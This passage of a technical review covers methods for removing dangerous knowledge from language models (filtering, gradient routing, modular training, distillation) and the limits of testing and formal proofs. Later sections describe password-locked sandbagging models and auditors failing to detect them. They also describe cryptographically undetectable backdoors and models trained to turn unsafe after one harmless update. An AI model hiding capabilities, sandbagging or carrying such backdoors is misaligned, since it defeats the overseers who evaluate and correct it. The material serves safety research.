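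The 7,000-fold figure describes the models before anyone tampers with them, so it also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute. Rathi and Radford tested tampering separately, by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. Token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times, and document filtering only 1.5 times.

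That is a much weaker result for document filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two tests cover different subjects and measure recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues also set their filters to remove too much rather than too little, while Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance the two kinds of error. So knowing only that training data was filtered is little help in predicting how hard a capability is to recover.

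The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. One model, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria. The filtered models' performance dropped slightly in biology and did not measurably drop in other subjects.

The token-filtered models had little trouble learning to refuse medical questions, even though their limited understanding of medicine might have prevented it. After refusal training, the model with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

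### Confining what the model learns

Gradient routing keeps the dangerous text in the training data and controls which weights learn from it. In ordinary training, the network processes a text and the training program computes the loss. The program then works backwards through the network to find each weight's gradient, which tells it how to change that weight to lower the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update to weight $j$ is

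$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from text $x$ and 0 if it may not. Ordinary training is the case where the mask is always 1.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned this into a removal method. They first add extra units to some of the network's layers. They then train the network from scratch, limiting what the original units learn from chosen words in the forget set, so that the extra units learn most of it. Finally, they delete the extra units and fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair any damage. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, with every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland in the forget set.

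A developer who can label the dangerous text could delete it, so routing needs an advantage over filtering. Cloud and colleagues found one that they call *absorption*. In one experiment they routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, related text that nobody labelled tends to train that part too. With filtering, a document that the filter misses trains the whole network.

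*Selective gradient masking* (SGTM), from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is a stricter version. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each block of layers they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training then depends on the article:

- On biology articles the whole network runs, but only the reserved weights change.
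- On a tenth of the other articles the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all remaining articles training proceeds as usual and can change any weight. Some of these articles contain unlabelled biology, which absorption should draw into the reserved weights.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU and with two filters. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The three percentage columns show how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss, so 99% corresponds to a 100-fold slowdown. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's loss.

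| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models spent the saved compute on other articles and learned more from them.

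The training set held about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker needed about two thirds of that amount of biology text to undo SGTM, but only about a tenth to undo RMU. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was missing from the SGTM model, and the match with the stricter filter is what the definition of absence requires.

SGTM may only have hidden some of the biology knowledge, though. It leaves a model slightly worse at general knowledge, which might itself slow relearning. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on partly trained filtered models with the same general loss. The SGTM model at first relearned biology faster than the model with only biology filtered out, and then the two converged. They take this as a sign that SGTM erased some knowledge superficially.

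The settings in the table wouldn't work well for a provider that wanted to keep the complete model for approved users and delete the reserved weights for everyone else, because even before deletion the model had a biology penalty of 85%. The small reserved part had not learned much biology. Looser settings gave a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after, which made the complete model more useful but the removal less thorough.

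### Removable modules

A provider may want to offer virology to one group of users and cybersecurity to another. With filtering, each combination requires its own model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get them all from one training run. Their method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), adds several small modules to each layer, one per restricted subject. The output of the layer is

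$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Setting $m_i$ to 0 takes module $i$ out.

During training, a batch of virology text passes through the main block and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the shared weights with a probability the developer chooses. A batch of ordinary text updates the shared weights, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the main block adapts to it.

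Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{s(\ell)}{s(\ell_0)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the treated model's loss on a subject, $\ell_0$ is the final loss of an ordinary model of the same size, and $s$ gives the training step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached the treated model's loss at step 3,000, the ratio is 0.3. This ratio is the inverse of a slowdown, but it is not interchangeable with the figures for token filtering, because Roland and colleagues compare each model with earlier stages of a model of the same size, while Rathi and Radford compare theirs with fully trained models of other sizes.

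The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories, with four restricted topics, including alien encounters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible on the forget set. The adapter method is another modular approach, in which the developer trains the main network without the restricted topics, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added matrices for each restricted topic.

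| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. The target is therefore the filtered models' score rather than zero, and GRAM comes very close to it. With the alien module removed, a prompt about a strange whirring sound led to a story about robots instead of a spaceship.

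Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the restricted subjects. Each subject made up 0.25% of the data. GRAM roughly matched filtering in what it kept and removed, with a fifth as much training, because filtering needed five separate models.

They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. For both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased, while general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in their training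 procedure.

Roland and colleagues' fine-tuning test was mild. They trained each model on 512 passages (about 0.5 million tokens) on each removed subject, repeating them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But the attack on the models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would bring back part of the capability. They also used the same sample for every model size, so it equaled about 1.3% of the text on each subject in the 800-million-parameter run but only about 0.2% in the largest. Some of the apparent gain in robustness with scale therefore comes from the attack shrinking relative to the training text.

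GRAM also doesn't separate the subjects completely. In the dual-use runs, Roland and colleagues set the probability of updating the shared weights to 0.5, so those weights learned directly from the restricted text in about half of the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear and Lisp batches. Removing a module doesn't undo that learning. In their tests on children's stories, raising the probability from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and from 0.78 to 0.97 after fine-tuning. By setting this probability, the developer chooses how much restricted knowledge to let into the shared weights in exchange for a better model.

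The adapter method allows a cleaner argument because its added matrices supply the restricted knowledge, and removing them leaves a network that never trained on the labelled restricted text. In BLADE, by contrast, the frozen weights contain the knowledge and the added matrices suppress it. In the 800-million-parameter runs, the adapters did about as well as GRAM, although Roland and colleagues think the small amount of restricted data favoured the adapters. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once and when many labels were missing.

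### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

A developer who has already trained a model on all the data can still use it to teach a new one through *distillation*, in which a student model with new weights learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student distilled from a model that has undergone unlearning also inherits the knowledge hidden in that model.

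Lee and colleagues first trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions. All three models now behaved alike, but when they were trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed.

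The two models gave nearly identical predictions, even though Korean was hidden in one and absent from the other. This is direct evidence that a model's answers can't show whether a capability is absent. An unlearning method could therefore match the outputs of a retrained model perfectly, which is the usual goal, and still leave the knowledge in the weights.

In practice the developer has no English-only teacher, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers instead. The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In one test, the model was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. A MaxEnt teacher got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems, while an RMU teacher got 62% and 6.8%.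 The RMU teacher's student was more robust than its teacher, but less robust than the students of better teachers.

Training a new student from random weights is expensive. To save some of the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model only partly and then repair it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. In between, more damage means more robustness and a longer repair.

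At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data. These results come from the small language and arithmetic models, though Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP. For a leading model, even 60% of a training run costs a great deal of money. But developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, and they could apply unlearning first.

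### When the labels are wrong

Every method that acts on the training data depends on identifying which text is dangerous. Filters miss some dangerous text and flag some harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. When errors were rare, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They suggest removing more text than necessary, arguing that a large enough model can learn the useful material from what is left. In their experiments, this brought models closer to the combination they wanted, but the heaviest filters also did the most harm to other knowledge.

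Defenders of gradient routing have a stronger reply, because absorption can make up for missing labels. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model that learned English and Spanish stories and was supposed to lose Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They define the *leakage* as

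$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

For a filter, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM, but 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary. The researchers had to change the sizes of GRAM's modules to get this result.

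Both tests are probably easier than real conditions. The unlabelled Spanish looked just like the labelled Spanish, so it is not surprising that the same weights absorbed it. The documents that a real classifier misses will often be unusual, such as an engineering paper that describes a laboratory method, and absorption may work less well on those. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier and SGTM still removed more biology than either filter.

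It is also unclear whether the documents a filter misses matter more or less in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

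### Useful knowledge and cost

A developer who filters out virology still needs a more capable model for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model first and then teaching a copy the restricted material, which they expect to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. This difference depends on the attacker having less data and computing power, since both would do the same kind of training. With GRAM and SGTM, the model instead learns the restricted material during the original training run.

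None of this helps if the dangerous and useful capabilities are the same. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap heavily. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science gives some idea of how much separation can harm even subjects the developer wanted to keep.

These methods require modest extra compute if the developer plans ahead. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the training compute, and SGTM slowed general learning by about 5%. GRAM used no more training compute than an ordinary model, although Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a production system would take significant effort. But if developers discover a danger only after training, there is no module to remove, and even UNDO saves only part of the compute needed for another full run.

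### Stand-ins and small models

None of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, Rathi and Radford used medicine as the test domain, and both Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues relied on how well their models predicted text. A model that predicts virology papers badly probably knows little virology, but its prediction error doesn't show which tasks it can still do.

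The choice of stand-in matters because the filters look for text about a subject. Rathi and Radford concede that such text is only a proxy for the text that builds a capability, and that some influential passages may not mention the subject at all. A model can learn to plan an experiment, or to diagnose why one failed, from ordinary chemistry and biology texts. There is therefore much stronger evidence that filtering removes facts than that it removes practical ability.

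The models are also small. The largest, from *Deep Ignorance*, has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until the unfiltered version answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Qwen3-8B, which is not much bigger, scores 74%. A leading model has far more general knowledge it could use to work out what the filter removed. The trends up to 5 billion parameters are encouraging, but they are trends in how well models predict text, not in how well they infer missing facts.

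Finally, a released model usually goes through further training that teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Rathi and Radford gave their filtered models some instruction training, and the models did not regain the medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues skipped this stage. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules.

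## The view that only a proof over all inputs is enough

Supporters of unlearning, their critics and the researchers who filter training data all test models by asking questions, trying prompt attacks or fine-tuning. These tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, so they can't show that a capability won't appear for any input. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, argue that a proof should replace the test set as the evidence that an edit removed a skill, at least for networks small enough to allow one.

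### A skill that survives between the tests

Uddin and colleagues' main negative result concerns small networks whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. One output of the network, $g_A(x)$, is positive when the network exercises skill A. Removing the skill from a region $R$ of inputs means that $g_A(x) \leq 0$ for every $x$ in $R$. They prove that, whichever finite set of points a developer tests, some edited network passes every test and still has the skill somewhere in $R$.

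The proof builds such a network, using only the first input number, $x_0$. A finite list of test points contains finitely many values of $x_0$, so there is a gap between two neighbouring values. Choose a point $c$ inside the gap and a width $w$ small enough that everything from $c-w$ to $c+w$ also lies inside it. Let $s = x_0 - c$ be the position relative to $c$. Three neurons then compute

$$\text{tent}(x_0) = \beta\,\rho(s + w) - 2\beta\,\rho(s) + \beta\,\rho(s - w)$$

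where $\rho(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the height. Below $c-w$ all three terms are zero. Between $c-w$ and $c$ only the first is active, so the sum climbs to $\beta w$. At $c$ the second term starts to pull it down twice as fast as the first pushes it up, and the sum is back at zero when it reaches $c+w$. From there on the third term keeps it at zero. The graph looks like a tent on flat ground.

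The last step is to lower the output by half the tent's height:

$$g_A(x) = \text{tent}(x_0) - \frac{\beta w}{2}$$

The output is positive wherever $x_0$ lies within $w/2$ of $c$, and whoever builds the network can make this band as narrow as they like. At every test point, however, the tent is zero and the output is negative, so the developer wrongly concludes that the skill is gone.

Uddin and colleagues built an example with two inputs. It passed tests at all 40,401 points of a 201-by-201 grid and at another 300 random points. A solver, a program that either finds an input with a given property or proves that none exists, then found an input for which the skill still worked. The skill had survived in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

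This example is contrived, since somebody had to know the test points before placing the tent. The researchers therefore also trained networks in the ordinary way and searched for edits with the same fault. They found three among 160 networks with four or five inputs, and none among 160 networks with two or three. Each of the three edited networks passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and checks that another skill still worked, but the solver found a surviving input in each. The rate is low and may be quite different in larger networks, but these cases show that the fault can arise without anyone intending it.

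The theorem covers deterministic tests that see only a model's outputs, including adaptive tests, in which each question depends on the earlier answers. An adversary can fool an adaptive tester by running the test on a network that has really lost the skill, noting which points the tester tries, and adding a tent in a gap between them. The altered network gives the same answers, so the tester asks the same questions and reaches the same verdict. The theorem doesn't cover testers who choose points at random or who inspect the weights.

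It also needs inputs that can vary continuously, but prompts are discrete sequences of tokens. There are only finitely many prompts of any given length, so a tester could in principle try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to test in practice.

### What random tests add

If a surviving pocket fills a share $\delta$ of the region, $m$ random tests hit it $m\delta$ times on average and all miss it with probability $(1-\delta)^m$. The edit in the constructed example went undetected on a regular grid, but a large random search would have exposed it. The grid spacing implies a region about 0.4 wide, so the band fills about 0.15% of that region, and 40,401 random tests would hit it about 60 times. The 300 random tests that Uddin and colleagues ran had roughly a 64% chance of missing it.

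The pockets that arose in ordinary training are much smaller. Uddin and colleagues tried two million random points without hitting one, which implies, with 95% confidence, that they fill less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. For a pocket of that size, the expected number of hits in 40,401 random tests is

$$40{,}401 \times 1.5 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.06$$

so a tester would miss it about 94% of the time.

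If $m$ random tests fail to trigger the capability, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about $3/m$ of inputs drawn the same way would trigger it. This bound is useful if people's inputs will be distributed much like the tester's. It is much less reassuring when an attacker is searching for an input that works, because the attacker needs only one, and one billionth of $10^{100}$ prompts is still $10^{91}$ prompts.

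### Capabilities behind a password

To find out how often testers miss a hidden capability, researchers need models that they know have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write programs as bad as those of a 1-billion-parameter model without the password. The researchers could confirm that the capability was still there by including the password.

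Fine-tuning usually exposed the hidden capability. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, was less reliable because the model must sometimes produce a good answer by chance. This rarely happened in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one. Reinforcement learning's unreliability matters for dangerous capabilities beyond human expertise, because nobody could write demonstrations of them.

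*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one team could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, in models prepared by another team. Two of the five models were password-locked, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and examining activations, the auditing team had correctly identified one locked model, but it had missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two of the five correctly.

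Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task always restored the locked models' full performance. But it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score didn't show that a model had been locked. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one subject often unlocked others. The contest involved only one team and a handful of models, so it can't establish how often auditors fail, but it does show that competent people with a week or two each can fail badly.

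The most effective attack also depends on how the capability was hidden. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of a Mistral model, one with a password lock and one with circuit breaking to suppress the capability. The table gives each version's accuracy after four attacks.

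| Attack | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Random noise added to all weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 57.1% |

The last attack trains only a few new parameters, at the attention heads whose activity becomes least connected with that of related heads when the model underperforms. It worked on both versions. A tester would have badly underestimated the circuit-broken model by relying on worked examples, or the password-locked model by relying on ordinary fine-tuning. Results also varied widely between fine-tuning runs on the password-locked model.

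### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts. Cryptography allows much stronger locks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could add a backdoor to any classifier. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output.

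Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The developer builds this check into the network alongside the original classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check sets the output. Otherwise, the network returns the original classifier's output.

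Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This holds even for someone who has the altered model's weights, though they might notice that the network contains a signature check. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The theorem concerns classifiers, but a developer could in principle put a language model's knowledge of virology behind the same kind of check, so that prompting without the key would not reveal it.

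Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. The dishonest developer trains the network as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, which still look random but contain a secret pattern. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which much of the newest cryptography depends. For another type, it would require solving a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis, which researchers also believe is infeasible.

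Both types have a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs also need weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that a later extension to language models relies on a still impractical method of scrambling programs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to a class of deep networks. The altered weights have almost the same probability distribution as honest ones, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector. But the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, and the backdoor only makes pairs of different inputs produce nearly the same output, which doesn't conceal a skill. They also note that anyone can outdo the 2022 lattice-based backdoor without knowing its key, so the key's value is unclear.

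These results are a problem for proofs as well as for tests. Suppose that no small change to the input could ever flip the answers of an honestly trained network, and that an efficient program could prove this from the weights. The program could never prove it for a network with a backdoor, because a small change to the input can flip that network's answers. Running the program would therefore reveal which networks had backdoors, which is infeasible for these types of network. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. A developer could avoid the problem by also proving something about the training, such as that the random numbers were generated honestly.

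### One harmless update

Even testing a model on every possible prompt would not show how it will behave after its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, using the fact that different weights can compute the same function.

A model with two weights shows the idea. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$. In one version both weights are 1. In another $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both versions return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other:

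$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta G w_2, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \eta G w_1$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $w_1 w_2$. If $\eta G = 0.01$, both weights of the first version drop to 0.99, and it now multiplies its input by 0.98. In the second version $w_1$ becomes 9.999 and $w_2$ becomes 0. The same small update has barely affected one model and wiped out the other.

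Bakman and colleagues do this by replacing two successive layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but $A$ changes the effect of the next training step. If the network has enough spare units, someone can choose $A$ so that one step on a given set of harmless data makes the model produce a forbidden answer of their choice. The number of forbidden answers that can be set up in a network this way grows in proportion to the number of spare units.

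They then trained real language models to behave this way, using a training objective instead of the exact matrix construction. The objective rewarded good behavior before a training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples and bad behavior after it. After that step, the altered Llama-3.2-3B's score on the TOFU questions it was supposed to have forgotten rose from 0 to 1, the maximum. On a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95% to 9%. The unaltered Llama hardly changed after the same step.

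The effect depended partly on the update data. Other examples from the same collection triggered it, but examples from a set of mathematics problems left the TOFU score at 0 and had little effect on safety. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that models become like this without deliberate training. They also concede that a sufficiently thorough test might detect something before the update, because the language models don't use the exact construction.

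A provider can deal with much of this by retesting the model after each update. That doesn't help once the weights are public, because other people then update the model.

### How a solver proves that a skill has gone

The tent escapes every test on the grid because a tester sees only separate points. A solver that has the weights can reason about all the points between them. Suppose an edited network with one neuron computes

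$$g_A(x) = \rho(x - 0.5) - 0.6$$

for inputs from 0 to 1. To prove removal, the solver looks for an input with $g_A(x) > 0$. If $x$ is at most 0.5, the neuron is off and the output is $-0.6$. If $x$ is larger, the output is $x - 1.1$, which is positive only when $x$ exceeds 1.1, and such an input is out of range. Two cases have covered infinitely many inputs. In the same way, the solver can prove preservation of another skill by showing that no input in its region makes that skill's output zero or negative.

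Uddin and colleagues use a general-purpose solver called Z3. They convert every weight to an exact fraction and split each neuron into its on and off cases. Z3 can then find an input that violates the claim or prove that none exists. They enlarge the region of inputs step by step to find out how far the claim holds.

The largest network they handled exactly is a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) with activations eight numbers wide and inputs of six tokens. Its skill A was spread over one attention head and three neurons, and the edit switched off all four. Z3 proved that skill A was gone and skill B still worked for every possible sequence of tokens, even with small amounts of noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens. The proof that skill A was gone held for noise of up to 0.016 in each number. The proof that skill B still worked held up to 0.013,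 compared with 0.034 before the edit, so the edit made B less robust to noise.

Such proofs are difficult because each neuron can double the number of cases. Z3 took 40 seconds to check one claim about a one-headed version of this network without noise. For a network twice as wide, with two heads and eight-token inputs, it did not finish within the five-minute limit.

*Bound propagation* goes further by giving up exactness. It passes a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits that the outputs can't exceed. Like the static analysis of aircraft code, it never proves anything false, though it may fail to prove some things that are true. It can also handle the exponentials and divisions of a standard transformer, which Z3 can't represent exactly.

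Uddin and colleagues used this method to certify an edit to a standard transformer with two layers, each 64 numbers wide. They proved that the removal holds for noise of up to 0.0091. The smallest noise with which their attack brought the skill back was 0.03, so they don't know whether the removal holds between those two values.

Replacing a single token moved the network's internal numbers by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified distance. The certificate for the standard transformer therefore covers small disturbances around an input but not a reworded prompt. The exact proof for the simplified transformer covers every possible prompt, but only because that network is so small.

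### Removal and non-interference

An output can still reveal information even when it is proven to stay below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero, and the output is $-5$ when a certain virus can infect humans and $-3$ when it can't. The skill counts as removed because the output is never positive, but anyone who can read the exact value learns the answer. Proud and Fram exploited something similar in language models when they ranked possible answers by the probability of a "yes".

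*Non-interference*, a term from computer security, is a stricter requirement. It means that changing the forbidden part of the input has no effect on the output at all. To check it, Uddin and colleagues give the solver two copies of the edited network and let their inputs, $x$ and $y$, differ only in the forbidden part. The solver then finds the largest possible difference between the outputs:

$$I = \max_{x,\,y}\left|g_A(x) - g_A(y)\right|$$

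Non-interference holds if $I = 0$. On the simplified transformer, $I$ was exactly 0. On a toy network in which the skills were deliberately entangled, the edit passed the removal proof but lowered $I$ only from 63 to 10. The forbidden input still considerably affected that network's output, although the output never crossed the threshold.

Non-interference is the more convincing result for someone who wants a capability disabled, and it still applies if somebody later changes the threshold. But it covers only the output the solver examined, so other parts of the network may still process the forbidden input, and a different edit could reconnect them to the output.

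### Proofs of accuracy and certificates of unlearning

Two other lines of research produce formal guarantees about trained models, but neither proves that a skill is gone. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a model is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

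The researchers then worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Using part of this explanation, they checked far fewer combinations and proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation took about $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2%.

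The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is incomplete. The unexplained parts of the network look like noise, and a proof has to cover the largest error that this noise could cause. In a network with many components, these worst-case errors build up until the guarantee is useless, even if the actual noise is small.

Proving removal is harder in one important respect, because the proof must cover every input. Gross and colleagues prove a lower limit on average accuracy, so their proofs can ignore some inputs. The 95.3% guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for. That is acceptable for showing that a model is good at something, but a claim of removal would fail if the skill appeared on any one of those inputs. Still, the work suggests that proofs might reach larger models by using an understanding of the model to avoid checking each input individually,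 though nobody yet understands a leading model's knowledge of virology well enough to do this.

*Certified unlearning* guarantees something about a procedure. It relaxes exact unlearning, in which the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and the retrained weights $\theta_{-f}$ have the same probability distribution. In the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out, the two distributions only have to be close. For every set $W$ of possible weights,

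$$\Pr[\theta_u \in W] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_{-f} \in W] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\theta_{-f} \in W] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_u \in W] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee, and if both are 0, unlearning is exact.

Let $W$ be the set of all weight settings with which a model would pass a virology exam, and take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. If retraining without the forget set produces such a model 1% of the time, certified unlearning produces one at most about 1.2% of the time. But suppose 90% of retrained models pass, because the forget set missed many documents or because the model can work out the answers from ordinary biology. The second inequality then requires at least 81% of the unlearned models to pass, so a procedure that meets the certificate must usually leave the skill in place.

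Triantafillou and colleagues therefore suggest calling this *untraining*. It removes the influence of only the listed examples. Removing a skill would also require removing the influence of every unlisted example that teaches it. The definition also describes many random runs of a procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model. The definition was designed largely for people who want their personal data deleted, and removing the influence of particular records is the right goal for them.

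### Size, specification and change

The most obvious objection to requiring proofs is that nobody can produce them for a useful model. Uddin and colleagues' standard transformer has two layers and is 64 numbers wide, while foundation models have billions of weights. Faster computers won't close that gap if the number of cases keeps doubling, and bound propagation suffers from the same accumulation of worst cases that weakened the compact proofs. The edit was also cruder than "removal" suggests. The researchers found no separate part of the standard transformer that performed skill A, so they blocked attention at certain input positions instead.

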